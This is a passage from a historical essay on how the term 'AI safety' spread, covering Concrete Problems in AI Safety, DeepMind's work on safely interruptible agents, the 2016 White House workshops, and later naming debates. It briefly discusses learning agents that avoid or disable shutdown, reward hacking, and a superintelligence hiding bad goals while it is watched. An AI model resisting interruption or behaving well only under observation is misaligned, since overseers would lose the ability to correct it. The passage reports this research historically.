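The main objection to this extrapolation is that it leaves out Bostrom's central difficulty, that a superintelligence with bad goals might behave well until nobody could stop it. The cleaning robot, by contrast, breaks the vase in plain view. Amodei and colleagues wrote that developers of today's fairly simple systems could correct reward hacking as they went along without too much harm. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought nobody could do this with a superintelligence. By the reasoning Yudkowsky had used against Steinhardt in 2013, success with simulated vases might reveal little about a machine that understood it was being tested. Amodei and colleagues came closest to this problem in their warning about trip wires, but they did not pursue it.

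The claim that Bostrom's scenarios are the same five problems in a more powerful system was a hypothesis that an experiment on a cleaning robot could not test. Amodei seems to have known this, as he said only that he hoped the work would "shed light" on longer-term issues.

Google's announcement is easier to criticise than the paper. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned that AI safety concerned minor problems with robots, and would not have learned that some people in the field feared for human survival. This suited a company that had invested heavily in AI. But a short blog post leaves out a great deal, and Amodei talked openly about the connection two months later. A fair conclusion is that the paper put the larger worry in the background, where a careful reader would find it, and that the publicity made it easy to miss. (Some people later complained that the name had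 become diluted.)

### DeepMind's red button

Shortly before the Google paper came out, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who listed both the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI as his affiliations, published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper addresses how to build a learning system that does not learn to avoid being switched off, a problem much closer to Bostrom's than those in the Google paper.

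Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside is therefore worth roughly 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. In the same way, a system that lost reward whenever somebody pressed its "big red button" might learn to disable the button.

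Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to make an interruption look like the robot's own choice. The robot normally picks actions by some rule, π. During an interruption a different rule, π_INT, takes over, for example one that makes the robot stop moving. Its overall behaviour is then a mixture of the two:

θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here *I* is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that such a call takes effect. At first θ must be below 1, because a robot that is always interrupted in some situation can never find out what would have happened next. Then θ rises towards 1 as the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong called a system safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

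They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already has this property, because it estimates the value of an action by assuming that the system will do the best possible thing next. Another method, Sarsa, uses whatever the system actually does next, so actions that a person forces on it distort its estimates, but a small change to Sarsa fixes this.

Orseau and Armstrong wrote that "some people" feared a "superintelligent" agent might resist shutdown; the quotation marks around "superintelligent" were theirs. As a counterexample, they proved that designers could make an idealised learner safely interruptible, though no real computer could run it. The proof shows that intelligence alone need not lead to resistance. But it assumes that the designers have already given the system a correct reward function, which MIRI and Russell regarded as one of the hardest parts of the problem.

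The paper's abstract and introduction do not contain the phrase "AI safety", and organizations that discussed the paper described it in other terms. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Oxford academics were working with DeepMind "to make artificial intelligence safer". MIRI's *New paper* (2016) classed it as research on "corrigibility", MIRI's term for the property of a system that helps its operators correct it, and explained its importance for superintelligent AI. OpenAI cited it as a sign of growing interest in "safety research" within machine learning. MIRI's newsletter (2016) called press coverage of the paper "often hyperbolic".

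Of these descriptions, only "safety research" also fitted a paper about a robot and a vase. With this umbrella label, OpenAI could put the two papers in one field without deciding whether superintelligence was a serious concern.

### The White House workshop and reports

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI. One of them, at Carnegie Mellon University on 28 June, was about safety. Its web page, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016), gives the example of a self-driving car that has to get through roadworks on a rainy night. The page reports that many technical leaders thought the main limit on the use of AI was now confidence in its safety, and that some experts considered this more important than better algorithms. It does not mention superintelligence. "Control" in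 the title meant that a system should operate in a controlled manner, a different sense from that in Bostrom's "control problem".

The workshop's organisers wanted AI researchers to work with the "assurance community", the engineers whose job is to show that a system is fit to use. Yampolskiy had borrowed the name of safety engineering in 2011, but not many of its methods. Now safety engineers themselves were invited, when Petras (2016) forwarded *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop* to their mailing list. In the university's press release, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) gave a practical reason for them to come, which was that AI could benefit people only to the extent that they believed they could trust it.

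People with longer-term worries also attended. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Amodei, FLI's Richard Mallah and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz among the speakers at a technical meeting the day before. Horvitz had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Manuela Veloso, an FLI grantee, spoke at the public event.

Conn, who watched all four White House events, noticed that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues and did not want to think about superintelligence. Yet when they described their own work, they kept bringing up control and transparency, which she thought advanced AI would also need. Her observation supports the idea that the two groups had problems in common. It also suggests that many of these researchers would have objected if told that their work on AI safety was about superintelligence.

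The government published its conclusions in October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which discusses safety in connection with AI that controls physical equipment. According to its summary, a "major challenge in AI safety" is to build systems that can move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where unpredictable things happen. Amodei and colleagues called this problem distributional shift. The summary recommends learning from people who build aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles. In a covering letter, two of President Obama's senior science and technology advisers wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed humans' broad intelligence within 20 years.

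The government had adopted the name mostly for the familiar kind of safety. Still, MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising", because the government had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk and recommended research on managing the challenges of "longer-term capabilities". MIRI and the White House now used the same name, though they still cared most about different kinds of safety.

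*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), a companion document from the National Science and Technology Council, set priorities for federal research. The fourth of its seven strategies is to "ensure the safety and security of AI systems". The plan calls for assurance, before AI comes into widespread use, that it will operate in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". The plan also uses the word "align", but under ethics and law, for systems that "align with ethical, legal, and societal goals". Hector Munoz-Avila, the NSF official who had contacted Russell after the open letter, contributed to the plan.

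The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, more than 150 times the value of FLI's grants. The plan did not reserve any particular share of this funding for safety, but a professor applying for federal money could now cite a government priority with "safety" in its title without having to mention catastrophic risks.

### Names in use at the end of 2016

Not everyone adopted the name. Russell called the centre he founded at Berkeley in 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In September, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, whose name sounds more like FLI's "beneficial" than like "safety". MIRI kept "alignment" for its technical work, and used "AI risk" for the danger and "AI safety" for the wider discussion. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*,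 for example, presents an agenda titled "Alignment for Advanced ML Systems".

The change was therefore incomplete. "AI safety" was the closest thing to a common name, because Google, OpenAI, FLI, MIRI and the US government had all used it within a few months of one another. But hardly any of them used only that term, and they did not all mean the same thing by it. The table quotes documents from the second half of 2016, or from June when no later document is as clear.

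| Organisation | What it called the work | What the name covered there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | "AI safety", with "accidents" for the problem itself | Unintended harm from learning systems, on any scale | Amodei and colleagues; Olah |
| OpenAI | "AI safety research" | Making AI do what people want | OpenAI |
| DeepMind | "Safe interruptibility" | Learning systems that do not resist being stopped | Orseau and Armstrong |
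| Future of Humanity Institute | Making AI "safer" | The same research as DeepMind's | Future of Humanity Institute |
| MIRI | "Alignment", "AI risk" and "AI safety" | Mainly future systems with general abilities | MIRI; MIRI |
| FLI | "AI safety research" | Both present and far more advanced systems | Conn |
| Open Philanthropy | "Potential risks from advanced AI" | Global catastrophes from future systems | Karnofsky |
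| US government | "AI safety" and the "safety and security of AI systems" | Mainly reliable behaviour outside the laboratory | National Science and Technology Council; National Science and Technology Council |

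## Why the plainer name looked respectable, and what it cost

In October 2016, the month of the White House report, Yampolskiy wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that "AI Safety" appeared to be the accepted name for the field among most top researchers. He was not a neutral observer, since he wrote in the same passage that he had coined the name in 2010, a year before the conference in Thessaloniki. He also exaggerated, because few organisations used only that name. But its use had spread widely in five years, for several possible reasons.

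| Possible reason | What one would expect to find if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Listeners already understood "safety" from engineering | Outsiders grasp "AI safety" at once, and less familiar names do worse with them |
| The name dropped the associations of an amateur movement | "Friendly AI" loses to any sober name, and it hardly matters which |
| The name was vague enough to use without accepting claims about superintelligence | Sceptics adopt it, while names tied to superintelligence stay with the people who fear it |
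| It suited officials and funders | Officials and funders adopt it early, and researchers follow them |
| Money, Bostrom's book and eminent supporters did the work | The name that the donors, the book and the supporters promoted wins, whatever it is |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Money and fame are the hardest to combine with the others, because if they were enough on their own, almost any name would have succeeded.

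### A word that engineers already knew

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, argued for the more familiar word in a forum post, *Branding*. He wrote that when engineers, politicians, bureaucrats or military leaders hear the word "safety", they "suddenly perk up and start nodding and smiling". He thought people across society could appreciate safety engineering, which he described as making sure that systems robustly do what you want. He wrote that people who hear "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means.

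Byrnes wrote this after "alignment" had spread, and he was arguing against that word. His post is a later judgement and doesn't report why anyone gave up "Friendly AI". He also didn't say who had nodded at him.

One reader replied that a friend had visited Washington and found that military leaders distinctly disliked the word "safety". Another suggested that this was because they deal in weapons, which make people unsafe. A third doubted that leaders with so much responsibility thought like that. Someone offered a better explanation, that a gun owner may happily learn to handle a firearm safely but bristle at a person who calls guns dangerous and wants to ban them. This reader would have said "control" instead to anyone who heard "safety" in the second way.

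The objector of 2014 had made the same complaint when he called "safe" a codeword, but he was imagining how engineers would react. This account was second-hand, but it concerned a real audience. Another reply cited the military research agency DARPA, which has run programmes called Safe Documents, Safe Genes and Safe Autonomy. Those titles are better evidence than either anecdote because the agency chose them itself, though they don't show how its staff would react to a stranger who told them their AI was unsafe.

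A newcomer could guess roughly what "AI safety" was about because the word "safety" was familiar from other fields. *AI Safety for Everyone* cites works on aircraft safety, internet safety and the safety of inactive ingredients in medicines.

The guess might well have been wrong. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) explain that safety scientists usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The acceptable level of risk depends on the industry and the system's purpose. By this standard, they argue, existential risk is a recent addition to the meaning of "safety". Extinction arguably fits the older definition, as the worst possible harm to human health, but people also use "existential risk" for futures in which humanity survives and loses control of its own affairs, and nobody wrote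 the safety rules for trains or reactors with that in mind.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that if research counted as AI safety only when it used the methods of safety engineers, the name would exclude the people who first used it for their own work. Training a vision system to cope with unfamiliar pictures would qualify, but Bostrom's arguments about a superintelligence's goals would not. The name therefore appealed to engineers partly because they misunderstood it, and Muehlhauser had been content to correct the misunderstanding later.

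A name didn't have to be familiar to succeed with researchers, either. David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the term for technical work on existential risk. He quotes the thesis in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026). Even if Byrnes is right that newcomers can't make sense of "alignment", specialists adopted it. Familiarity probably mattered more with officials and journalists, who had no time to learn a technical term.

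### Leaving the amateurs behind

According to Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), AI safety began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical of it. Its founders had good reason to want a name with no history. The best evidence that "Friendly AI" had become a handicap is a comment, apparently by Toby Ord, that he could never use the term with British officials.

That helps explain why "Friendly AI" fell out of favor, but not why "AI safety" became the general name. "Value alignment" and "high-assurance AI" didn't suggest film robots either. The most useful comparison is "the control problem", which sounded technical and came from an Oxford philosopher whose book was a bestseller. If a sober name with no embarrassing past were enough, "the control problem" should have caught on at least as well as "AI safety".

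The change of name also may not have done much to remove the amateur associations. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that its members published research on web forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had for years met such people on the edges of some academic conversations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual world, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that research on catastrophic risks and alignment still often meets with scepticism, even from experts.

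All three describe the field long after its name changed, and they can't show how much worse its reputation would have been under the old name. They do suggest that a professor who distrusted the forums in 2012 had much the same reason to distrust them ten years later.

A respectable term can also lose its respectability. Krueger recalls a researcher who told him recently, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

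### A name that sceptics could use

Krueger writes that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He views this as an effort to make concern about existential risk legitimate by widening the subject to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He gives "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example and calls the effort partially successful.

Krueger has been in the community for a long time, and his account fits much of what happened. People who doubted that superintelligence was a serious danger did take up the name. At the AI Security Institute, Krueger's colleague Yarin Gal described his own field as AI safety and left out the word "existential". If the field had been called "Friendly AI", someone with Gal's interests would probably not have belonged to it.

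Krueger's word "effort" is the weak point, because he was writing about ten years afterwards and doesn't say who made it. Documents from the time show that some people wanted a more respectable name, but not that they planned to win respect by including self-driving cars. Muehlhauser's favourite name in 2014, "AGI safety", left self-driving cars out, and in January 2015 CSER still used "AI safety researchers" only for people who worked on superintelligence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" introduced the broad definition in June 2016, after the name was already in use.

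Krueger's account therefore fits 2016 better than 2014, though even in 2016 Amodei had scientific reasons for studying present systems, as well as a wish for legitimacy.

The name's breadth does seem to have helped it once it was in use. Bostrom had defined "the control problem" as a problem about superintelligence, so someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could hardly claim to work on it, but could still claim to work on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the result using a distinction from philosophy between a group's "manifest" concept, which its members think they are using, and its "operative" concept, which they actually apply in practice. Many AI safety researchers would agree, if asked, that their field covers any harm from AI, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they often treat catastrophes caused by future systems as the real subject. A newcomer could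 therefore join the field on the broad definition without ever accepting the narrow one.

Byrnes also praised the breadth of the word "safety", but he wanted a term that covered many methods, including boxing, forecasting, strategy and building machines for limited tasks, as well as work on a machine's values. One of his readers agreed that "safety" covered more of the problem than either "control" or "alignment". But Byrnes, like Muehlhauser, was recommending "AGI safety", which is limited to one kind of machine. "AI safety" covers many kinds of harm as well as many methods. The sceptics needed a term that included many kinds of harm, but Krueger came to regret that it did.

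"Robust and beneficial AI" was an even broader name, but it still failed. It could include research on tax policy, and people could sign a letter about it without believing in superintelligence.

### What officials and funders wanted

Ahmed mentioned on the podcast that the term "artificial intelligence" began partly as a way to raise money. She cited *How Data Happened*, a history by Matt Jones and Chris Wiggins, which reports that the mathematician John McCarthy said he coined the term when he wanted a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. The order of events does not fit a similar origin for "AI safety". FLI called its grantees AI safety teams only after it had chosen them, Open Philanthropy kept its own name for the cause, and the White House followed Google and OpenAI.

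Officials and funders therefore took the name from researchers, or from people close to them, and spread it more widely. They may still have preferred it to the alternatives, since a civil servant can recommend research on safety without defending a prediction about superintelligence. The White House's advisers did so while playing down the chance of human-level machines within 20 years. But the name offered sceptical researchers much the same advantage, so it is hard to treat officials' preference as a separate cause.

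The British government has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Krueger says that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have conflated AI safety with "wokeness", which helps them dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction, and that some people now say "AI security" instead. "Safety" was a convenient word in Washington in 2016 partly because the Obama administration was in office.

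### Money, a bestseller and famous supporters

Critics of the field tend to attribute most of its success to money. Ahmed said on the podcast that AI safety would not have come to public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropies linked to the movement. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of a special issue of *First Monday* argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that this produced a supply of people who found jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

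*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed and her colleagues, describes how such a community keeps going. It examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides on a career reducing the risks of AI and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. She would pick up the name "AI safety" along the way, as students pick up the name of any subject, without anyone needing to persuade her that it was a good one.

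This account convincingly explains how the name lasted, but it is less useful for the years when the name was catching on, because most of the money came later. FLI gave out about $7 million in 2015. The FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency fortune that Ahmed's team began with, was making grants in 2022, and Ahmed says the community wasn't very big even then. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) calls AI safety a "nascent" field that still had no independent conference, despite endorsements from Russell and Bostrom and interest from philanthropists. The name was fairly well established by the end of 2016, when the field was still small.

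The rival names suggest that backing alone did not decide what the field was called. "Robust and beneficial" was backed by Musk's gift and an open letter with thousands of signatures, and "the control problem" by Bostrom's bestseller, but neither became the field's name.

This comparison can't show which difference mattered, because each losing name differed from "AI safety" in several ways at once. The slogan's backers didn't use it consistently, and Musk said "AI safety" in the statement that announced his gift. FLI doesn't seem to have tried to make the slogan the name of a field, and it didn't suit researchers as a label. "The control problem" named a single problem, engineers already had a discipline called control theory, and some people found the name adversarial. With only two losing names to compare, chance could also have played a part.

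A third comparison, between nearly identical names with different backing, gives more support to the explanation that money and fame spread the name. Yampolskiy proposed "AI safety engineering" in 2011 with no donor, bestseller or famous supporter. For the next three years hardly anyone adopted the name, and even he used others. Then came the book, the conference and the grants, and within two years "AI safety" was in a government report. Learning systems also improved a great deal in that time, which would have made any name for their dangers more useful, but the name evidently did not spread on its merits alone.

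The comparisons suggest that money and fame drew attention to the subject and spread whatever name its insiders used. By 2014 they often called it "AI safety". FLI's founders used the term with volunteers before they had any money to give away, and Open Philanthropy hired people who already used it. The qualities of the term mainly help explain why insiders had come to prefer it. Some of their reasons are recorded in arguments from 2014 about how researchers and officials would react.

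### How one might test the names

An experiment could have settled much of this. A researcher could show one short description of the field to several hundred computer scientists, officials and grant-makers, giving each person a version with a randomly chosen name, such as "Friendly AI", "AI safety", "the control problem" or "robust and beneficial AI". Half of them would also see a list of eminent supporters. The researcher would then ask participants whether they would read a paper on the subject, fund it or let a student work on it. If the list of supporters made a large difference and the names made hardly any, the explanation from money and fame would look much stronger. If sceptics accepted "AI safety" but not "the control problem", that would favour the explanation from vagueness.

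Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on names for the field. GovAI's *Appendix C* describes the closest in design, a survey of the American public. Respondents saw one of four terms at random ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and chose the applications they thought used it. For each of ten applications, the researchers tested whether the term had affected people's choices. Because running ten tests makes a false positive more likely, they applied a correction that makes each test harder to pass. The same method would work for "AI safety" and its rivals, but this survey compared names for a technology, and it sampled the public, who don't decide what scientists call their subject.

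*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which is closer in subject, tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons, including people's reluctance to think about death and the difficulty of connecting extinction with their own lives.

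That result supports the idea that a name that doesn't bring extinction to mind will put off fewer people, but only indirectly, because the test compared whole messages and not names for the field. It also measured what moved the public to act in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The people who had to accept or reject the name in 2014 were mostly academics, officials and donors deciding whether to take a subject seriously.

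Running the ideal experiment today wouldn't fully answer the question either, because a computer scientist who reacts badly to "AI safety" in 2026 may be thinking of the Trump administration, FTX or a colleague he dislikes, none of which he could have associated with the name in 2014.

### What the breadth cost

Once "AI safety" could include everyone, a listener could no longer tell from the name whether the speaker was worried about extinction. Krueger writes that people popularised the longer term "AI existential safety" to fight this dilution, a few years after the broad meaning of "AI safety" had seemed strategically useful. Others spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked that distinction because it grouped research on fairness with research on car crashes, two fields with little in common, and implied that any existential danger was far off.

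He had raised a related complaint earlier. Four years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", he and Andrew Critch wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Concern about that risk had started the field, and the name doesn't fully explain its apparent omission. Critch and Krueger gave several historical causes, including that computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their inventions might do.

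The meaning has also kept widening. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was about accidents and set deliberate abuse aside. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious uses such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Fearnley and Habli quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after a 2023 summit on AI safety that its declaration had stretched the word "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

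Critics from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination by present-day systems, have almost the opposite complaint, that "AI safety" means existential risk and very little else. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to spread harmful systems. Ahmed points out that people had worked on biased hiring software and mistaken arrests caused by face recognition for many years before a community called itself AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* says, in a passage Fearnley and Habli also quote, that attention to existential risk has perhaps overshadowed decades of work on making AI reliable.

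Krueger thinks the name came to include too many people, while its critics think a small group has kept it for itself. Both can be right, because the definition is broad but many of the people and organisations that use the name care most about catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined the links between more than 6,000 papers and found few connections between safety and ethics researchers, so the shared label had not made them one field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want practice to match the definition. They argue that AI safety should cover every kind of harm from AI, and that people who study bias should have a say whenever governments discuss AI safety.

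Those who defend the breadth can reply that concern about catastrophic AI needed researchers and methods that it would never have attracted as "Friendly AI". Scalable oversight is a good example. In 2016 the term described the problem of a cleaning robot that can't ask its owner about every sweet wrapper. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that it now covers ways of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor, which is much closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. In one method, called debate, a system defends its answer against a rival, often a copy of itself. The hope is that a person who couldn't have judged the answer alone can still judge who won.

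Researchers can test such methods before any superintelligence exists by choosing a subject, such as a branch of medicine, on which a system knows more than an ordinary person but less than an expert. The ordinary person supervises the system with the new method, and the expert then checks how well it worked. Success would give some hope that the method will also work where no human expert exists. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that today's systems are not superintelligent, so the result may not carry over, but researchers can at least run this test now.

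It is harder to show that the name made this possible. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, and two of them were worried about advanced AI well before 2016. Companies also needed better ways to supervise their systems in order to sell them, and might have paid for the research under any name. The broad label probably helped researchers with such worries publish in ordinary machine-learning venues and recruit colleagues who had never read Bostrom, but nobody has measured how much it helped.

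The safety case is a clearer example of a method from outside the field. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases more than 60 years ago, and Fearnley and Habli report that researchers are now adapting them to existential risks from AI. This is a change from 2011, when Yampolskiy borrowed the name of safety engineering but little of its practice. Fearnley and Habli also think safety cases could help with the vagueness, because a developer who writes one can be required to state which harms it covers.
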